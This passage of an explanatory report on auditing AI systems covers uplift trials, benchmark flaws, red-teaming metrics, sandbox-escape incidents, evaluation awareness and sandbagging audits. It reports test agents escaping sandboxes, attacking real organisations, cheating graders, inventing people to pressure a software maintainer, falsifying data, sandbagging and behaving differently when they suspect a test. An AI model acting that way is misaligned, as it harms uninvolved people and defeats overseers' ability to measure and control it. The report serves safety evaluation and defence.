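The two higher estimates were also above 16 hours, and METR regards horizons that long as unreliable with that set of tasks. In November 2026, METR published newer evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). These include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Longer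 tasks allow longer horizons to be measured, but timing people on them is harder, and the human times for the added tasks are estimates.

### From test scores to laboratory work

The auditor's claim about pathogens concerns what novices can do, and a model can score well on a test without helping them much. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A novice with the same model still has to handle the equipment, judge whether cells look healthy and notice when the advice is wrong. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. Questions written by experts may have high construct validity as a test of knowledge but low validity as a test of how much the model helps a beginner.

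Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this directly with a randomised controlled trial of the kind often called an uplift trial. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked without guidance on tasks that imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

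In the AI group, 5.2% (four people) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, compared with 6.6% (five people) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

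Other results suggest AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, though this difference was also just short of statistical significance. The AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

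The participants' records offer some possible reasons for the gap between test scores and laboratory results. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More skilled users might have gained more from the models.

These results don't show that a model released in late 2026 would be equally unhelpful. The newest model in the trial came out in August 2025, and both models and users' skills have changed since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. The measured success rate without AI should remain useful for longer. Organisers of a new trial that gives similar novices the same tasks can compare their results with it instead of with a guess. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted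 12%, nearly twice the actual figure.

The trial cost $1.9 million, more than three times the top estimate for an AAL-1 audit, and four people worked on it for over a year. One of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), says that four new frontier models appeared while it was running. He proposes running new trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper tests still predict what people can do. Auditors could then use the cheaper tests with more confidence between trials. The plan would not cover every threat, because a trial with teams of experts working on new weapons would be much harder to design and run safely.

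Benchmarks can also overstate ability in other fields. METR acknowledges that its older tasks are "cleaner" than most real work and that agents do worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it. In its November evaluations, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that models handle far shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests. His argument is weaker for hacking, where a program can often check whether an attempt succeeded.

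### Contaminated questions, faulty tools and inconsistent metrics

Contamination occurs when test questions or answers get into a model's training data, so that the model can repeat an answer it could not have worked out. This usually makes the model look more capable than it is. Publishing a benchmark lets other researchers check it but also makes contamination more likely. METR therefore keeps some tasks private and, when outside companies run open models for it, requires them not to retain the data. AI agents can also contaminate a test. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents had to improve other models, and some agents trained those models on the test data.

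A benchmark can also contain errors that elicitation cannot fix. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) examined 34 simulated tools in four benchmarks for AI agents and confirmed seven faulty tools and one problem with a grader. In MedAgentBench, a simulated patient record system, an agent that tries to change a record receives a message saying that the change succeeded, although the software changes nothing. The grader accepts that message as evidence. A high score therefore shows that the agent sent the right request, but not that it could check whether the record had changed.

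In another benchmark, a tool is supposed to add mobile data only to active phone lines, but the check for this had been disabled. The grader rewarded agents for adding data to suspended lines, and when Bellibatlu and colleagues repaired the tool, the grader marked the agents as failing. They built these test cases to expose the fault, and none of the benchmark's own reference solutions triggers it. The audit therefore proves that the grader can be wrong, but it doesn't show how many published scores are wrong. Their checking program also missed most of the faults they planted to test it, so there may be other faults it didn't find.

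Similar faults could affect tests of dangerous capabilities, which these benchmarks don't measure. A broken tool can hide a real ability by making a task impossible, while a lenient grader can cause a false alarm. Before trusting a score, an auditor can run a known correct solution and a deliberately wrong one through the grader, and read a sample of transcripts from both successes and failures.

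Even sound benchmarks may not be comparable. Solanke catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks and found that the same metric name often covers different calculations. "Attack success rate" can count every successful attack or only distinct strategies, and some related scores also grade how severe the result is. A "safety score" might measure whether a model leaks forbidden information or whether it follows medical ethics. Solanke did not count how often such clashes occur, so the size of the problem is unclear. Solanke also classes the code repositories of 137 of the benchmarks as stale, which makes faults in those benchmarks less likely to get fixed.

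### What gets easier with open weights

Because released weights stay fixed, another team can repeat an evaluation years later with a new scaffold, a larger budget or a different scoring rule. Testers with their own hardware also avoid the developer's usage limits and can keep their questions private. Those who rent a hosting service need one that runs the model correctly and consistently, because a faulty setup can make the model look weaker than it is.

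Testers can also try to fine-tune the refusals away themselves, but elicitation is still expensive. AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on its simulated attacks by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill. Many attackers could therefore do the same if they can pay for the hardware.

Open weights don't provide human baselines, make laboratory trials cheaper, or fix faulty benchmarks. Contamination is still hard to rule out if the developer keeps the training data private. Regular trials also offer less protection for open-weight models. The METR proposal assumes that developers can tighten their safeguards after a worrying result, and its author says this assumption fails for releases that can't be rolled back.

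Users of an open model will have years after its release to build better tools, and computing will probably get cheaper. The developer therefore has to estimate before release how capable later users could make the model. A pre-release score that was still rising when the testers ran out of tokens is weak evidence that the model will stay below a danger threshold.

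## Red-teaming a deployed system and its safeguards

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do without its safeguards. A deployed model has refusal training, filters and account monitoring, so the auditor must also test whether a determined person could get past them. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They found that most red-teaming of generative AI follows one pattern. Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to provoke bad behaviour, and analyse the results so that the developer can reduce that behaviour.

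### From a prohibited result to a retest

The auditor begins by writing down what counts as a failure. "A harmful answer" is too vague, but "a correct, specific laboratory instruction for making a pathogen on this list" tells testers what to try to elicit and lets a biologist judge whether they succeeded. Careless definitions produce meaningless results. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, one of which asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, so a model that answers the other nine may not have failed.

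She then recruits testers who match the threat model. For the pathogen claim, she needs biologists who can recognise a dangerous answer and people who are good at manipulating chatbots, and few people have both skills. She sets how many hours, attempts and accounts they get. If the developer suspends accounts that look suspicious, at least some testers should work under that rule, because the suspensions are part of the safeguards.

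People and programs do different parts of red-teaming. A person may notice an odd refusal and think of a new way around it. A program can then try thousands of variations and measure how often they work. Another program usually judges all the answers, while experts read a sample to see how often the judging program is wrong.

The auditor shares the successful attempts privately with the developer, who tries to fix the weakness. After the fix, the auditor repeats those attempts and adds new ones the developer has not seen, since a filter may have learned to block only the exact wording it was shown. She also sends ordinary biology questions, because a filter that blocks every mention of cells would pass the retest but be useless to a student. Without a retest, the public has only the developer's claim that the fix works, as happened with GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards.

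Her public report gives the total number of successful attempts for each kind of harm, along with the budget and the judge used. It does not include working prompts or describe how to build them.

### Why attack success rates rarely compare

The main result reported is usually the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the prohibited result. Two studies can report very different rates for the same system and both be correct.

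*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition or left the decision to the judge, the program that scored the answers.

They then used eight automated judges to score the same 1,040 answers, which came from two Llama models under one type of attack. The measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. With OpenAI's moderation tool, the rate was higher for the newer model, at 7.7% against 3.5%. With the HarmBench classifier, it was lower for the newer model, at 1.9% against 4.4%, though that gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Wan labelled all the answers by hand and found little difference between the models.

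Some of this was error, such as the moderation tool flagging refusals that mentioned bombs. Some also came from disagreement about what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, one model wrote an absurd story about pirates, which two judges flagged for violence and two treated as parody. Judging whether a model complied with a request often gives a different result from judging whether its answer could hurt anyone.

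Large differences survived the change of judge. All eight agreed that a second attack, which altered the model's internals, worked far more often than the first. The choice of judge matters most when successes are rare or borderline, which is where a well-defended commercial system ought to be. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives the formula:

measured rate = T × a + F × (1 − a)

Here a is the true success rate, T is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and F is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as successes. If a is 0.1%, T is 90% and F is 1%, the measured rate is about 1.1%, and more than nine in ten of the reported successes are false positives. Two systems with the same true rate can also get different scores, even when the judge is equally accurate on both. In the paper's example, both systems fail half the time and the judge is right 80% of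 the time on each, but the measured failure rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

The number of tries can matter even more. One published comparison reported 89% success for a new attack and 31% for an established one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* points out that the new method picked its most promising answer out of 392, while the established one got a single answer per goal. In a separate experiment with a Llama 2 model, repeating unaltered prompts 50 times, with the model's answers set to vary widely, reached 83% success. The best specialised attack in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, also with about 50 tries but with a different judge.

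Single prompts and conversations produce different rates too. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, tested eight open-weight models for Cisco, which sells the testing tool they used:

| Model | Success with one prompt | Success in a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B (Meta) | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 12.7% | 86.2% |
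| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Zhipu AI) | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma-3-1B (Google) | 15.3% | 25.9% |

Single-prompt attacks succeeded slightly less often on Qwen than on Gemma, but attacks carried out over a conversation succeeded more than three times as often on Qwen. Testing only single prompts would therefore make Qwen look slightly safer. Phi-4 and gpt-oss-20b have the same success rate on one of these two tests and differ by almost 15 points on the other.

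The study is good evidence that testing single prompts is not enough, but weaker evidence of how much the conversation adds. For the first column, each model received 1,024 prompts from Cisco's private collection. For the second, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, pursued 96 other malicious goals over five to ten turns on average, adjusting to each reply. The columns therefore differ in goals and number of chances to succeed, as well as in format. GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged whether its own attacks had worked, and Chang and colleagues warn of both false positives and false negatives. They describe the increase as twofold to tenfold, but the ratios in their table range from about 1.7 to 8.5. Gemma's low rate may partly reflect its size, since a model with one billion parameters may be too weak to carry out some requests.

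A hospital also can't use the study to predict how its own chatbot would do, because the testers had no details of any filters around the models. A hospital that runs Mistral's model behind a good filter might see a much lower rate than 93%, and a closed product tested with its filters on would have the same advantage. Rates are comparable only when studies use the same goals, judge, number of tries, conversation length and filter settings. Wan and colleagues also suggest scoring the results with more than one judge to see whether the conclusion holds.

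### What a clean result still allows

Suppose the auditor sends the chatbot 3,000 requests and none produces the prohibited result. If her requests are independent and representative of what users send, she can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.1%, because ruling out a rate of p at that confidence level takes about 3/p random requests.

At a failure rate of 0.1%, a service that handles 10 million such requests a day would have 10,000 failures a day, and her result is consistent with any number up to that. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, she would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

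An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each independent try has a chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A 1% chance per try becomes about 63% after 100 tries. The 0.1% rate that the auditor could not rule out becomes about 63% after 1,000 tries.

Real adversaries break the assumptions behind both calculations. They look for the rare requests that work, so a limit on the average failure rate is a poor guide to what they can achieve. Chang and colleagues cite a study of 12 defences in which fixed attacks often had success rates near zero, while attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

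Their tries aren't independent either. An attacker learns from each refusal and can copy what worked for somebody else, so later tries are more likely to succeed than the formula implies. The formula can also overestimate an attacker's success. Suppose the average chance of success is 1%, but half of the attacker's goals have a 2% chance per try and the model always refuses the other half. After 100 tries at each goal, he achieves about 43% of his goals, rather than the 63% the formula gives. A developer that suspends his account after ten tries lowers the figure further, unless he opens another.

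The auditor's own trials may not be independent. If a program generated her 3,000 requests from 30 basic ideas, her effective sample size is closer to 30 than to 3,000. The 0.1% limit is informative about how often ordinary users will stumble on a failure, provided that she sampled their real requests. For attackers, she should let people or programs adapt their attempts, and report how often they succeed within 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tries.

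### Who takes part, and what they miss

Testers find the problems they think to look for and can recognise. Wan and colleagues used only English prompts, and Chang and colleagues left other languages, images, audio and tool-using agents to future work, so neither result shows how a system responds to a dangerous request in Bengali, for example.

Translating the prompts solves only part of this, because somebody must also judge the replies, and people judge the same content differently across languages and cultures. Wan and colleagues found that annotators who program can tell whether harmful code would run, but may find an invented claim about an unfamiliar country plausible. Automated judges also miss some successful attacks. OpenAI's moderation tool has no category for misinformation, and most of the successful attacks it missed in their experiment were requests for misinformation. Stereotyping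 and hate speech are even harder to judge, because reasonable people disagree about individual cases.

Inviting the public to red-team brings in more languages and experiences. Singh and colleagues object that public events usually let people test only systems that companies have already built. A participant can report that a chatbot gives bad advice about her community, but she had no say in whether it should advise on that subject at all. They want people's everyday experience of harm to inform development much earlier. They also value the events as public education, which is a separate benefit from finding out whether a product is safe.

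Who takes part also matters to the charge that red-teaming is for show. A developer can choose friendly testers, give them a few days with a finished product and announce that it "red-teamed" the model, whatever they found. Practitioners with experience in other fields told Singh and colleagues that using "red-teaming" to mean only prompting ignores what those fields learned. Military and security red teams also examine an organisation's routines and assumptions, where failures often begin.

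Red-teaming can be useful without measuring anything, because one working attack proves that a safeguard can fail, and the developer can then repair it. Outside testers at AISI and its US counterpart have found weaknesses in OpenAI's products that the company says it fixed. This is the best defense of red-teaming, but it applies only to exercises that lead to repairs, not to those that produce only an announcement. To judge which kind an exercise was, an outsider can check whether the testers could have delayed the release, whether they chose their own targets, and whether they were allowed back in to check the repair.

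### Tests that reached real systems

Testing an AI agent for hacking ability can do more damage than testing a chatbot's answers, because the agent can run programs and attack computers, often with the usual filters off. In 2026, several of these tests affected uninvolved people and companies.

The largest case was the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to work without internet access or contact with one another. They exploited flaws in shared infrastructure to gain both. According to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised channel.

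The test itself contributed to the incident. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident came from those 198. Agents that could not solve a task rarely gave up, and some began looking for answers on other companies' systems. Most had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they kept going because they expected the grader to check their method too. It did not, so attacking Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

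OpenAI had several warnings. An internal team noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing, although those leading the response did not yet understand what the agents had been doing. By July 8, the agents could again exchange messages and reach the internet.

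OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reports six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left a connection open, so they did not need to escape the environment to reach the internet.

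The three models involved behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation. Malicious software it published ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

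AISI deliberately gave the agents it was testing internet access so that they could download tools. In August, its *Incident Report* disclosed that the agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

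Some of AISI's prompts wrongly led the agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. This doesn't fully explain why agents went out of bounds, because they also did so in runs where they had what they needed. In July, Anthropic considered its three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, which fixing one network setting would not have corrected.

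### What a test environment needs

These cases suggest that testers should plan for an agent that tries to escape its test environment. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep the models off the internet by default and to verify this before every evaluation. Before the real test, testers should have the model try to break out under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox (an isolated computing environment).

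Testing an agent without internet access may understate what it could do, since real attackers use the internet. Testers can put copies of common tools inside the sandbox, but whatever supplies those copies must be sealed too. OpenAI's agents got out through the service that provided their software. AISI will still allow internet access, but will require its staff to justify each use.

Instructions should also set limits. AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. Anthropic recommends orders such as "You should not access the internet" over claims such as "You do not have internet access". In Anthropic's own tests, that claim was false and gave Claude a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

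Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution. This is difficult when testing the most advanced abilities, because the most informative tasks are those no model has solved. One option is to include such a task only if a person has solved it within the rules, and to let the agent report that it is stuck without a larger penalty than it would get for failing.

Someone needs to monitor a test while it runs. AISI's general security monitoring detected the suspicious traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began. Anthropic has since built a program that blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's experience in June shows that an alert is of little use unless the person who receives it understands it and is willing to stop a valuable test because of it.

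Good records help when all of this fails. Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one underlying fault, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. The commentary argues that an evaluator who discovers a faulty setup months later should be able to tell each customer whether it affected their runs. Without records, customers and anyone the agents reached might never find out.

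Auditors have no accepted standard yet for judging whether a sandbox is good enough. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder found almost nothing that scores how well a single sandbox contains an agent. He favours a draft scheme from March 2026 that grades seven layers of protection, including the network, passwords and record-keeping. The scheme gives one point out of four to a restriction that the agent can ignore.

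Developers can make rules like Anthropic's a condition of access to their unreleased models, but nobody can impose them on someone who has downloaded an open-weight model. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable hacking abilities soon. A university group that tests an open model will have to build its own sandbox, monitoring and means of stopping the test.

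## Searching for behaviour that a model conceals

Capability tests and red-teaming both assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. An auditor who collects 30,000 harmless answers can normally conclude that failures are rare. But if the model recognised her questions as a test, she has learned only how it behaves when it detects a test, and asking more questions of the same kind won't show her how it behaves in ordinary use.

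A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It may also deliberately perform below its ability, which is called sandbagging. A model that sandbagged on an auditor's biology questions could look too weak to help a novice do harm, and the developer might release it with fewer safeguards than it needs. A model can also underperform without scheming to do so. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that a clumsy attempt to erase dangerous knowledge may only hide it, and that a malicious developer could train a model to fail evaluators' tests.

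### How often models recognise a test

Testers can ask a model to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that leading closed models do this much better than chance. Four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing. Given one transcript of a test and one of a real conversation, these models would rate the test as more test-like about 80% of the time.

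A model that can spot a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested without a prompt to do so. Developers' system cards therefore usually count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it is being tested. Testers can also look for signs of awareness in the model's activations. The rates below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an OpenAI study described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), and an Anthropic system card quoted in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

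| Model and setting | What testers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's deception and sabotage tests, maximum reasoning effort | Mentions in written reasoning | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated coding tasks from OpenAI staff | Mentions in written reasoning | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same coding tasks | Mentions in written reasoning | 2.8% |
| Six models, OpenAI's test of whether they respect warnings | Mentions in written reasoning | 57.0–83.7% |
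| The same six models, comparable real use | Mentions in written reasoning | 4.6–23.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's automated behaviour tests | Internal signs of awareness linked to a choice the model made | 43% |

The rates are not comparable across methods, but several have risen over time when measured the same way. Anthropic's measure rose from 32% for Claude Opus 5 to 36% for Opus 5.5. At the second-highest effort setting Apollo reported, Astra mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5.

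*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), which tested how hints about preferences affect written reasoning, found much lower rates, below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, was one of the exceptions. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can detect when they are being evaluated.

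### What a model does once it recognises a test

The usual fear is that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment that found this in Claude Fable 5.2. Telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence cut the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and the drop comes from a single test environment.

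In OpenAI's study, by contrast, all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. The models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts in which they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those in which they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, so some of the gap may come from differences in the tasks.

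Researchers can also intervene on a model's internals to suppress its awareness of being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which this sometimes made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to misbehave when offered a tempting opportunity. With Claude Opus 4.6, suppression modestly increased cooperation with harmful instructions, according to Anthropic's system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggested that the model may be more willing to assist misuse in real life than in tests, or that suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse in any setting. For open-weight reasoning models, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing remarks about being in a test changed the answers little, if at all.

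An auditor therefore can't apply a standard correction to her results. She has to measure the effect for each model and test. The main complaint from cheema is that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of this effect.

Without such an estimate, even a large improvement can be hard to interpret. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. But Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days.

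The same doubt applies to bad results. AISI ran simulated hacking tests in which Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access. The model often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it rightly believes the environment is fake, the finding is less alarming. But Mythos 5 had already mistaken real systems for a simulation, so an auditor shouldn't dismiss an attack because the model called its target fake.

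Making tests more realistic helps for a while. OpenAI replayed 54,218 real coding tasks with a simulator that supplied the results of the model's commands. When a judging model had to pick the real recording from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. But OpenAI warns that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

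### Auditing games

With an ordinary model, nobody knows what an investigation missed. Researchers address this with auditing games, in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and other teams, who don't know what it is, try to find it.

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a game in which four teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. The researchers had trained the model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers instead of doing what the developer wanted, and to conceal that objective under questioning. Three of the teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). People can therefore uncover an objective that a model was trained to conceal. The game didn't test how often they would report a hidden objective in a model that had none, because it included no such models.

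Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, included decoys in their sandbagging game. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a hidden "password", and the other three did not sandbag. The red team trained the two sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model so that their failures would look genuine. It also gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives.

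A blue team of similar size then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and study activations, but not train the models. In a second phase, it had 80 more person-hours and could fine-tune them. To classify a model correctly, the team had to be at least 90% confident that a sandbagger was sandbagging, or at most 50% confident that an innocent model was. Its overall confidence that each model was sandbagging was:

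| Model | What it really did | First phase | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Innocent, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Innocent, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it wrote that Cedar was the only model fit for release. It was most suspicious of Yew, which was the team's small trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected Yew to do better because it was larger, and mistook its ordinary failures for deceit. The scoring rules probably encouraged the team to exaggerate its confidence, but its judgements in the first phase were still worse than random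 guesses.

Prompting misled the team because models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved as much as those that were, even with unrelated prompts. Fine-tuning worked much better. When the team trained Cedar repeatedly on one correct worked answer from a test, its scores on that test rose sharply. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises, but later analysis showed that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. Fine-tuning also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, including Baobab, which gained 10 points on science questions, so a higher score doesn't prove sandbagging.

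That ambiguity matters less to an auditor who wants to know what a model can do. She can fine-tune the model on a correct answer and use the higher score, whatever caused the lower one. Taylor and colleagues recommend this to developers as a short-term remedy. The method needs a correct example of the same kind of task, since training on other tasks did not reliably expose selective sandbagging. To check the claim about pathogens, somebody would have to write a correct answer to a dangerous question of the same kind. The game also had only two sandbaggers and one blue team, too few to estimate an error rate for any method.

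### AuditBench and automated investigators

Auditing games with human investigators are slow, and an investigator who has learned the answer cannot play the same game again. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human investigators with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to examine. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with invented documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

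The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The extra tools changed that as follows:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Text completion, where the model continues raw text outside the chat format, with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
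| User simulation, where the model writes the user's next message, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, where the investigator chooses the first words of the reply, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without automatic prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

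The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. The tools added nothing without automatic prompts, in which a second model writes many varied inputs and gives the investigator all the results.

Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap", meaning that a tool can reveal useful evidence when researchers test it alone but fail to help an investigating agent. One reason is that agents often don't use the tool. They never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Tools can also distract agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. The honesty tool made models admit to faults they didn't have, and agents then followed these false leads.

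An agent can also have the right evidence and fail to recognise what it means. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the known test cases. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable parts, highlighted features related to the format of programming problems. But the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked whether the model cheated.

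A stronger investigator might close some of this gap, and a person might recognise clues that Haiku missed. The scores may also overstate how well the tools work. The agent isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses, and every model had a hidden behaviour, so AuditBench doesn't measure the false accusations that defeated AISI's blue team.

### What internal evidence and written reasoning add

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, was rarely the best way to find a behaviour in AuditBench. On models with hidden scepticism about AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, but two of the automatic prompting tools reached 15. In AISI's game, however, the blue team's best evidence in the first phase came from inside the models. A probe, a simple program trained to use a model's activations to tell honest from dishonest statements,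 correctly gave Cedar high scores on many tasks. But double negatives also triggered the probe in Baobab, which was innocent, and the team didn't trust the probe enough to follow it.

Interpretability can reveal what real models leave out of their text. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5's internals showed awareness that some destructive actions were transgressive while it was carrying them out. *Evaluation Awareness*, a web summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, showed internal signs of awareness of a test in 6.8% of conversation turns but mentioned it in only 1.1%. An auditor who read only the text would have missed most of these cases. Internal measures can also mislead. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) raises the problem that a probe may respond to the format of test questions instead of to awareness.

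Written reasoning is much easier to use, because an auditor can read it without special tools and it may contain an explicit plan. It can also help her tell whether a model tried and failed at a task or failed on purpose, which is often impossible to tell from its actions alone.

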